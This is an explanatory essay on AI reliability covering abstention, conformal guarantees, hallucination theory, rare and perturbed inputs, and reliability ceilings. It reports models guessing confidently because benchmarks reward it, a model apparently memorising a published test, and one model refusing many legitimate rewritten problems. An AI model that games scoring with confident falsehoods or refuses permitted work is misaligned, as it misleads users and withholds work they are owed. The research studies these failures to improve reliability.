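
Model judges can be tuned to err toward rejection. Zhang and colleagues counted a Lean statement as faithful only if two judges from different model families both accepted it. In a random sample, this rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers 91.5% of the time. It rarely accepted an unfaithful statement, though it rejected some faithful ones. A false rejection is less harmful because it requires only another attempt, while a false acceptance puts an error in the system's output.

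Adding judges helps less than the odds formula predicts. Two independent judges that each accept 5% of wrong answers would multiply the odds by 400, but real judges tend to miss the same errors, as the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did.

### Answering only when confident

When no answer passes the check, or no good check exists, a system can decline to answer or refer the case to a person. Pan and colleagues would count this as reliable behaviour if the system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. Both options lower coverage, the share of questions that the system answers.

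The usual method is to answer only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Suppose that a well-calibrated model receives 1,000 questions and is 99% confident about 600 of them, 90% confident about 300 and 50% confident about 100:

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86 | 8.6% |
| 80% | 90% | 36 | 4.0% |
| 95% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |

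No threshold gets this model's error rate below 1%, because it is never more than 99% confident. A threshold is useless if confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, as with the code reviewer that always states 70% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence has not consistently become better at separating the two.

Developers can estimate confidence from token probabilities, by asking the model how confident it is, or by sampling several answers and measuring their agreement. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on trivia, school arithmetic and programming. Two methods based on agreement among samples did best overall, although the ranking depended on the task. Agreement reveals chance errors but not systematic ones. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong, and a method based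 on agreement would have treated its consistency as a sign of confidence.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods choose the threshold in a way that gives a mathematical guarantee, even if the model is badly calibrated. To decide when a system should answer, a developer first runs it on n test questions with known answers. For any threshold, let w be the number of these questions that the system would answer wrongly. The developer chooses the lowest threshold for which

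(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The system then gives a wrong answer to the next question with probability at most α. Adding one to w counts the next question as a wrong answer. With 999 test questions and α = 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine wrong answers.

The best-known conformal method returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The developer scores how badly the right answer to each test question fits the model's predictions, then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of test questions and α is the error rate the developer will accept. For a new question, the system returns every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. This set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α if the new question comes from the same source as the test questions, because the right answer's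 score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. A cautious system could decline to act unless the set contains exactly one answer.

Both guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that the test questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. This condition fails if customers start asking about a new product, or if each case depends on the one before, a problem Pan and colleagues warn of in streaming data.

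The guarantees also hold only on average over possible sets of test questions, so an unlucky set can lead to a threshold that is too low. They cover all questions together, including those the system declines. If α is 1% and the system answers only a tenth of the questions, up to 10% of its answers could be wrong without violating the first guarantee. Good results on common questions can also hide bad results on others.

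High reliability takes a lot of test data. Even if w is zero, n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 999 questions for an α of 0.1% and 99,999 for 0.001%.

### Why training produces confident falsehoods

A model may give a confident answer when it should decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper argues that such hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and persist because of how developers grade models afterwards.

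The argument about pretraining applies even if every training text is true. It compares generating valid text with the apparently easier job of classifying texts as valid or not. Any language model can act as a classifier by counting a text as valid if it assigns that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous texts. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on an equal mix of real texts and random errors, and prove that

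generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own texts and how often real texts have a probability above 1/|E|. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model can't tell true statements from false ones on some subject, it will therefore generate false ones.

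Birthdays are such a subject, because they follow no pattern and a model can only memorise them. The researchers estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training data using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which the training data mentions many times.

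The exact theorem includes corrections. Let N be the number of training examples and s the share of them whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. For s = 20% and a billion examples, the limit is 18.9% before subtracting δ, but for a million examples it is only 7.7%. The researchers also describe an algorithm whose error rate comes close to s, so nobody could prove a much higher limit. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not allow for prompts or for the answer "I don't know".

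Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives tokens rather than letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly. Models can also repeat falsehoods from their training data.

Hallucination can still be avoided. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it is badly calibrated as a model of text. Vempala says in a talk, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

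### How grading rewards guessing

Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, could score declining lower than an answer with factual errors.

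*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini would rank higher on accuracy, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

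The researchers then tried a simple safeguard on four stronger models. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If not, the system declined to answer. The error rates below follow from the published scores with and without a penalty:

| Model | Right, without safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
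|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Errors fell sharply, by about two-thirds for three of the models, but accuracy fell too. A developer who mainly wanted a high accuracy score would therefore reject the safeguard.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. They want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little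 influence by comparison.

When the instructions stated the scoring, the models declined more often at higher thresholds in all but one case. But without the safeguard, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong. With stated scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

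### Objections and newer models

The theorem applies only to pretrained models working from memory, while most people use models with further training, and often with a search engine. It also doesn't explain why models have so often invented references. Published works usually appear many times in training data, so few references should be facts that occur only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is how models represent such information.

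The evidence that grading causes hallucination is indirect. The experiment changed the instructions given to models that were already trained, so it doesn't show that different benchmarks would lead companies to train their models differently. GPT-5-mini learned to often decline to answer while leaderboards still ranked models mainly by accuracy, which suggests that developers have other reasons to reduce errors.

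Stated penalties also make a test less like ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. At a confidence threshold of 99.9%, the penalty is 999 points, so a model's score would depend almost entirely on a few errors.

More recent models differ greatly in how often they guess. Live in the Future lists hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is the share of questions a model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-5.5 was still guessing this often months after researchers at OpenAI, its developer, had explained why models guess.

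## Rare cases and unfamiliar inputs

A model that guesses does most harm on questions its training did not prepare it for. Such questions can be hard for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to process home-insurance claims:

| Kind of case | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | The training data contains only a few like it | An old mine collapses under a house |
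| Unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution | The training data contains nothing like it | A fire starts in a type of home battery that went on sale after training ended |
| Altered | A familiar case with changed details or wording | A pipe bursts, and the customer also mentions what a neighbour's repair cost |

A rare case requires knowledge the model may have encountered only once or twice. An unfamiliar case requires it to extend what it learned from other situations. In an altered case, the model already has the necessary skill, but a detail such as the neighbour's bill can make it apply that skill wrongly.

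### Why average accuracy hides these cases

Suppose 9,700 of every 10,000 claims are routine, and the model gets 99% of those right but only 80% of the 300 unusual ones. It makes 97 errors on routine claims and 60 on unusual ones, so its overall accuracy is 98.4%. A test of 500 claims would include about 15 unusual ones. If accuracy on those fell from 80% to 60%, the test score would drop by only 0.6 percentage points.

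Developers tend to fix common errors first because they are the easiest to find. If they cut errors on routine claims tenfold, average accuracy rises to 99.3%, and the unusual claims account for 86% of all errors, up from 38%. Even getting every routine claim right would raise the average to only 99.4%. To reach 99.9%, the model would also have to get about 97% of the unusual claims right.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) warns that common evaluation practices hide failures on rare cases and make it harder to hold anyone accountable for the serious ones. Scoring each kind of case separately would help, but only for the kinds testers have thought of.

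### How often a fact appears in training data

Models know least about the subjects that their training data seldom mentions. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites work by Kandpal and colleagues, who found that accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents mentioning the person or thing it concerned. The paper adds the effect of model size. Across four families of models, recall followed an S-shaped curve of this form:

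p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln N + c ln f))

Here p is the chance of recalling a fact, N is the size of the model, f is how often the topic appears, and a, b and c are constants. A larger model can therefore make up for a rarer topic, but each time the topic becomes ten times rarer, the model has to grow by a factor of 10^(c/b) to stay equally accurate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reviews earlier studies and notes that larger models still do significantly worse on rare facts than on common ones.

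*Anchored Decoding* (2026) found the same pattern in biographies written by Llama 3.1 70B, where a much smaller share of the claims was correct for rarely mentioned people than for well-known ones. The paper's method reduces the risk of copying protected text by keeping the model's output close to that of a much smaller model, but it can also make rare cases worse. When the researchers applied it strictly, accuracy fell for everyone, and as they relaxed it, accuracy recovered more slowly for rarely mentioned people.

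*LMEnt* (2025) counted how often pairs of subjects and answers appeared during training and found that frequency alone did not determine which facts a model learned or forgot. When a fact appeared in training and how texts referred to its subject may also matter.

Arbitrary facts take many examples to learn because knowing one doesn't help with another. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem that learning m unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error rate of ε takes at least on the order of (m/ε²) log(m/δ) examples, where δ is the permitted chance of missing that target. Halving the error rate would then take four times as many examples. This overestimates the number needed when the data has no errors. If all the facts came up equally often, a program that remembered everything it saw would need only about m ln(m/δ) examples, or 18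 million for a million facts and a δ of 1%. In practice, some facts come up far less often than others. It takes about a billion documents to encounter a fact once if it appears in only one in a billion.

### Familiar problems with changed details

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Models did worse on these variants than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) extends the test to nine languages, including Swahili and Twi, in which the altered problems are also rare inputs.

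The researchers took these drops as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) gives a more specific explanation. Qu and Gomes studied Llama-3.3-70B on problems such as one in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. They copied internal signals from one problem to another and found that the model first strips away the story, then plans the operations, inserts the numbers and calculates (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18.

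An irrelevant clause disrupted the planning stage, where certain attention heads, which pass information between parts of the text, picked it up. Strengthening some of these heads by the same factor corrected about half of the failures without retraining, so the model already had the skill it needed for at least those problems.

Stronger models are much less affected by such changes. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 graded variants of the same 100 problems. Rewording, typing errors, new formatting and irrelevant sentences hardly affected o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 89% on the original problems to 68% when irrelevant sentences were added. The score gives more weight to larger changes.

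But these three models objected to only 7–8% of questions with an impossible premise, and usually calculated an answer instead. A comparable error for an insurer would be paying a claim for damage dated 31 February. The instructions asked for a number, which may have discouraged objections, but this can't fully explain the result, because the models objected to more than 90% of questions that lacked essential information under the same instructions.

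Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harsher changes in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They rewrote competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as spelling words backwards or interleaving two problems, and told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy, while open-weight models lost up to 54% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the rewritten problems.

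A model can also do well on a published test and fail on close variants of it. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked models what short Python programs would output. They used 684 programs, each with its published input and ten altered ones:

| Model | Accuracy on published inputs | Accuracy on altered inputs | Programs with every prediction right |
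|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56% |

GPT-5.2 may have partly memorised the published test. When the researchers changed only the instructions, its accuracy on the published inputs also fell, to 76%. They ran each model on its default settings, so more reasoning might have improved GPT-5.2's results. Its errors were concentrated in certain programs. If they had been spread evenly, it would have got every prediction right for only about 10% of programs.

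*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) introduced misleading material, including confusions of correlation with causation, partway through long scientific tasks. The scores of Claude Opus 5, a recent model, fell by more than 40 points on some measures and by only a few on others.

### Families of near-identical questions

Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, wrote 60 programming questions and made 100 variants of each by changing a number or a piece of text. They gave every variant to 22 models five times at each of two temperature settings. No model solved all 60 families, and the best solved every variant every time in only 27. GPT-4o's results show how temperature affects the kind of error:

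| Result for a family of 100 variants | Families at default temperature | Families at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt right | 13 | 26 |
| Some errors, but no variant wrong all five times | 26 | 10 |
| At least one variant wrong all five times, others solved | 19 | 21 |
| Every attempt wrong | 2 | 3 |

Setting the temperature to zero removed many of the chance errors, but it did not reduce the number of families in which GPT-4o repeatedly failed on a particular variant.

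One question required a function that counts the parts of a table containing exactly p numbers. Llama-3.1-405B wrote five correct programs when p was 107 and five wrong ones when p was 111. One of the wrong programs counted only the numbers that weren't zero.

Five attempts per variant aren't always enough to distinguish systematic errors from bad luck. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each variant, it will fail all five attempts on about one variant in 100, so 64% of families would appear to contain a systematic failure. At a 90% chance, only 0.1% would. The evidence is therefore strongest for families where a model solved nearly every other variant. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably solve many more families.

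### Training on more and harder cases

The most direct remedy for rare cases is to add more training data or extra copies of the rare documents already in it. But more data also brings in new facts that appear only once. Fine-tuning can add facts later, but *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* cites a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that models learn new facts slowly this way and hallucinate more once they have learned them.

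Synthetic variants are better suited to altered cases, since a template can produce thousands of problems with known answers. Developers still have to check them, because a language model may accidentally change the problem when it writes a variant. Golsefid's automatic checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 generated questions. Repeated training on generated text can also make a model lose rare patterns, so using variants to improve results on altered cases may worsen results on rare ones.

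Testing a model on random variants of a problem misses many failures. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) search for the variants that a model is most likely to get wrong. Their software changes one name or number at a time and compares the model's internal signals with those from 200 correct answers to the same template. It keeps the 16 variants whose signals differ most and repeats the process. With a small Llama model, accuracy on the kept variants fell to zero within six rounds for a typical template. For Qwen-2.5-72B, accuracy dropped 9.0% from the original problems to the variants found by the search, but only 2.2% to random variants.

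The researchers then retrained the small model on problems it had failed and tested it on templates it had not seen. Its accuracy rose from 69% to 73% after training on the easiest third of the failures, and to 83% after training on the hardest third. However, the new problems were still school arithmetic. A search like this also needs a template that defines what may change, and nobody has one for an unfamiliar claim.

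### Documents, longer reasoning and ordinary code

Retrieval searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. It helps most with rare facts, because the answer no longer has to rely on what the model learned in training, but it fails if the search finds the wrong document or no relevant document exists.

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to notice an irrelevant detail or correct a mistake, but the evidence that it helps with altered inputs is mixed. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 was about equally accurate with and without its thinking mode on clean text, but typing errors cut its accuracy in thinking mode by 14.7 points, the largest drop among the leading systems tested. The sample was small, however, and in Golsefid's tests typing errors hardly affected the reasoning model o4-mini. Earlier reasoning can also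 interfere with later reasoning. When Golikov and colleagues gave open-weight models several unrelated problems in one prompt, accuracy on the last problem fell.

Ordinary code can take over steps with exact rules. For example, the model can pick out the amounts in a claim, and a program can add them up and apply the policy limit. The program works for any numbers, however unfamiliar. But this would not fix the failures that Qu and Gomes traced to planning, because the program would still carry out the wrong operations if the model chose them.

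### Restricting and screening inputs

An insurer can also limit what the system accepts. A form with fixed fields has no place for the neighbour's bill, and a rule can send any claim outside a list of approved types to a person. Pan and colleagues use the term "operational envelope" for the users, inputs, tools and other conditions a system is designed for. Restrictions mean that fewer altered and unfamiliar cases reach the system, but it also handles fewer claims overall. They can also make an unfamiliar claim look routine. If the form has no option for a battery fire, for example, a customer may choose "electrical fault".

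Automatic detection is meant to flag unusual cases as they arrive. In tests by Mondorf and colleagues on a small Llama model, standard measures of how surprising a question looked were hardly better than chance at predicting errors. A better method compared the model's internal signals during each answer with those from earlier correct answers. By this measure, a wrong answer was more unusual than a right one 74–80% of the time.

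That is too weak for a dependable safeguard. If the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, a detector at the top of this range that stopped a tenth of the right answers would catch just under half of the wrong ones. The test covered only variants of known templates, so it doesn't show whether a completely unfamiliar input would be easier to spot.

### Failures that testing has not found

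Most of these methods work best on failures that developers already know about. Suppose an insurer tests its system on 10,000 claims and finds 100 failures. Fifteen causes account for 75 of them, and the other 25 each have a different cause. The developers fix all 40 causes without introducing new errors, and the system then passes every test.

Turing's method, which Kalai and colleagues used for birthdays, estimates the remaining error rate. Since 25 causes appeared exactly once in 10,000 claims, the chance that a new claim fails from a cause not yet seen is about 0.25%. Accuracy on new claims has therefore risen from 99% to about 99.75%, although a rerun of the tests would show 100%.

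The estimate also assumes that new claims resemble the tested ones, but using the system can change what people submit. If claims become quicker to make, people may submit ones they wouldn't have bothered with otherwise. Customers and fraudsters may learn which phrases get a claim paid. Honarvar and colleagues point out that software increasingly writes prompts for language models, which makes odd values more likely than when people write them. Pan and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for such changes. Monitoring can show that inputs have changed, but the insurer then needs new tests to measure how well the system handles them.

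### Evidence that better models generalise

Better models handle more cases that nobody prepared them for. In a study by Spiess and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro predicted every output correctly for 97% of programs, including on altered inputs generated for the study. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason raised its accuracy from 36% to 65% on the published inputs and from 34% to 63% on the altered ones, so almost all of the improvement carried over.

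Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, is stronger evidence because no training text could have contained a proof. But Lean, a proof checker, rejected any faulty attempt, so the model needed to succeed only once. An insurer has no such check on an unfamiliar claim and needs the first answer to be right.

Size alone doesn't explain why some models generalise better, and training evidently matters too. GPT-5 Nano did better than GPT-5.2 on altered inputs. In the search by Mondorf and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B lost 2.3%, while the similarly sized Qwen model lost 9.0%.

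Generalisation also requires a pattern to extend, and many rare facts don't follow one. A better model may learn to ignore the neighbour's repair bill, but it can't work out the payment limit in a policy it has never seen.

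## Missing information and the need for a grounded world model

A customer asks an insurer's chatbot whether her policy covers a burst pipe. The insurer sells two policies, only one of which covers burst pipes, and she doesn't say which one she has. The chatbot, like any system given only her message, can only guess. More training wouldn't help, because that information isn't in the input.

Missing information limits every system, whatever its design. Some critics of language models go further and argue that a system trained to predict text never acquires a working picture of the world, so it can't become highly reliable even when it has all the facts it needs.

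### The reliability ceiling

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) uses entropy to measure how much the input reveals about the right output. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty, counted in bits. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a yes-or-no question with a 90% chance of "yes" has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

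Let X be the input and Y the right output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone reads the input, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them is the mutual information, I(X;Y). The reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty that the input removes:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Four versions of the burst-pipe question show how it works:

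| Situation | H(Y) | H(Y\|X) | Reliability ceiling | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of customers are covered, and the message gives no clue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 90% are covered, and the message gives no clue | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 90% |
| Half are covered, and the message has a clue that is right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 90% |
| Half are covered, and the message includes the policy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

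The ceiling is different from the best possible success rate, which is 90% in both the second and third situations. In the second, a chatbot can reach 90% by always answering "yes", but the ceiling is 0 because the message gives it no information about the right answer. In the third, the ceiling is 0.53 because the chatbot learns something from each message.

The ceiling follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It states that processing some data can't add information about anything else. A model turns the input X into an internal representation T, and turns that into an output Ŷ. Each stage can lose information about the right output but can't gain any:

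I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Sampling doesn't raise this ceiling, because the random numbers are independent of the customer's policy. A larger model doesn't either, because the proof assumes nothing about the size or design of T. The proof also doesn't assume that T is a computer, so the same ceiling applies to a clerk who reads the same message. In practice a clerk often does better, but only because she can look up the policy or call the customer.

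For success itself, Majumdar uses a separate measure, the probability that the output is acceptably close to the right one. A formula connects the two measures:

failure rate ≥ (H(Y) − log₂ 2N) / (L log₂ V) − R*

Here L is the length of the output in tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary, and N is the largest number of right answers that a single output can be close enough to. The minimum failure rate this formula gives is often far too low. If the answer is one of 1,000 equally likely codes, each a single token, and the input gives no clue, the minimum is 90%, although any guess will be wrong 99.9% of the time. In the first situation in the table, the minimum is zero, although half of all guesses must fail.

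### Facts to look up and matters of taste

Some missing information exists and somebody could supply it, such as the customer's policy. Other information has no fixed value. If someone asks for a moving poem, no document can settle which poem is right, because readers disagree about what is moving. Majumdar calls the first kind of context C_r and the second C_u, and splits the distance to a perfect ceiling accordingly:

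1 − R* = I(C_r;Y|X) / H(Y) + I(C_u;Y|X,C_r) / H(Y)

The first term is the resolvable gap and the second is the subjective gap. They divide tasks into three kinds:

| Kind of task | Highest ceiling with all available context | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable: no gap | 1, with no extra context | Arithmetic, formal proofs, programs with complete specifications |
| Ideally verifiable: a resolvable gap only | 1 | Factual questions, medical diagnosis, programs with unclear specifications |
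| Unverifiable: a subjective gap | Below 1 | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

Many different programs can meet the same specification, so Majumdar counts programs that behave identically as the same output.

When the ceiling is 1, missing information can't explain a model's mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had everything it needed to calculate 35 × 43 and still got it wrong. Adam Kalai's birthday is a less obvious case. The question has only one right answer, so the formula gives a ceiling of 1, and DeepSeek-V3 failed because it hadn't learned the date. But Majumdar counts missing world knowledge as part of the resolvable gap. On either view, putting the date in the prompt solves the problem.

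Published benchmark scores offer some evidence for these ceilings. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models score about the same, well below the maximum. On mathematics benchmarks where the leading models score about the same, their scores are nearly perfect. Scores on Natural Questions and QuAC, which have more ambiguous questions, look more like those on the writing benchmarks. This fits the theory, but faulty answer keys or inconsistent graders would also keep scores below the maximum. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe a task's ceiling directly and that how to estimate it statistically remains an open problem.

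### Theorems that hallucination is inevitable

Other results concern questions that do have a right answer. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that every language model must answer some questions wrongly, regardless of its design or training. People often cite this as proof that hallucination can never be solved.

The proof treats a model as a computable function, which is a program that takes in one text and returns another. A "ground truth" assigns one correct answer to every prompt, and a model hallucinates if it ever gives a different one. Xu and colleagues list the models in one direction and the prompts in the other, and then construct a ground truth that contradicts the answers on the diagonal:

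| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Constructed truth | no | yes | no |

Model 0 is wrong on prompt 0, model 1 on prompt 1, and so on down the list. More training doesn't help, because the list can include every stage of every model's training. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each prompt differs from the answers of all models up to that point in the list, so model 5 is wrong on prompt 5 and every later prompt.

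But this ground truth is defined only to contradict the models. If a program can compute the right answers on some subject, that program is a perfect model of the subject, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem also applies to conventional software, such as flight-control programs, because these are computable functions too. No program can compute every function, but controlling an aircraft doesn't require one that can.

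Some impossible questions are less artificial. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Mohsin and colleagues use this to show that any model will answer infinitely many such questions wrongly. If a model made only finitely many errors, a programmer could store the right answers to those questions in a table, and the model and table together would do what Turing proved impossible. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives a simpler example, a request for a sentence that the model cannot generate.

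Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these results assume the model has to answer. They also point out that current models can't do tasks in which the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem, such as writing out every n-letter string from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 40 there are more than a trillion strings, so a person would fail too.

None of this determines how often a model is wrong on ordinary questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still hardly ever be wrong in use. Suppose that one prompt accounts for half of all use, a second for a quarter, a third for an eighth, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 prompts and wrong on the rest will be wrong about once in a million uses.

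Suzuki and colleagues' proof relies on a program that memorises its training examples. Very long prompts are rare, so a large enough set of examples will include almost every prompt the program is likely to receive. This would take far more data than anyone could collect, since there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible prompts of just 20 characters, even if they contain only letters and spaces. The proof also assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains, which excludes unfamiliar cases. Suzuki and colleagues use the program, which they don't recommend building, to show that frequent hallucinations must be explained by a model's data or algorithm and not by the diagonal argument.

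Xu and colleagues conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids. This doesn't follow from their theorem, which gives no error rate, though it may be good advice. The bound that Kalai and colleagues proved for facts that occur once in the training data is more informative about ordinary use.

### The claim that predicting text is not enough

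The critics' argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards a language model for predicting text.
2. A model can predict text well without an accurate model of the situations that the text describes.
3. Without such a model, it will fail when a situation differs from those in its training text.
4. Real work includes enough of these situations to keep the failure rate high.

It would follow that text prediction alone can't produce a highly reliable system. LeCun, Marcus, and Coveney and Succi each defend a different version of this claim.

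LeCun thinks designers should give a system an explicit model that predicts the results of the system's actions, instead of having it generate one token after another and accumulate errors.

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Gary Marcus (2025) argues that predicting the words in a sentence is not the same as deep comprehension. He cites Grok 3 as evidence that scale doesn't eliminate unreliability. It used 15 times as much computing power as Grok 2, but its answers to him still included an earthquake in Montana that never happened, and it couldn't label the parts of a bicycle. Models have improved enormously since he wrote this in February 2025, but Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy, so his complaint is not simply out of date.

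In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) cite a result by Calude and Longo that large data sets contain huge numbers of meaningless correlations purely because of their size. They argue that scientists separate true correlations from false ones by building "world models", and that scaling up is far too expensive a substitute. However, a model won't necessarily rely on these meaningless correlations. A pattern that occurred by accident in the training data won't help predict new text, and developers can test for that. Coveney and Succi accept that more data still reduces errors, although very slowly.

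The first premise is true of pretraining but leaves out later reward-based training, in which an answer must be right, not just sound likely, to earn a reward. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the job. For example, an insurer can restrict a chatbot to routine claims. The second and third premises can be tested.

### A world model is not the same as grounding

Critics often say that language models need a "grounded world model", which combines two different ideas, a world model and grounding. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, because researchers use it for learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of system. Here, a world model is an internal representation that predicts how a situation changes, including after an action. It doesn't have to cover every aspect of the world. Grounding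 is a connection between a system's output and the facts, through documents, tools, sensors or experience.

A system can have a world model without being grounded. If someone enters the wrong position into a chess program, the program has a perfect model of how the pieces move, but it may recommend a move that is impossible on the real board. A system can also be grounded without having a world model. A program that copies the payment limit from a customer's policy is grounded, but it can't predict anything.

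An insurer needs both a world model and evidence about the specific case. A world model can predict that a pipe may burst if it freezes, but the insurer needs a report, a photograph or a sensor to learn whether this customer's pipe burst. Even a perfect world model does not raise the reliability ceiling, because it adds nothing to the input.

### What models learn from sequences alone

Board games are a good test of whether a model can learn about a situation from sequences of symbols, because researchers know the exact state of the board. Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of Othello moves. They then trained a simpler program, called a probe, to read the position of the pieces from the model's internal signals.

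*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers check whether a model uses such a representation. They alter the internal signals that represent the board and see whether the model's next moves change as if the board had changed. This guards against the possibility that the probe learned the board's layout from its own training instead of finding it in the model. But a representation of the current board is only part of a world model, which must also predict what happens next.

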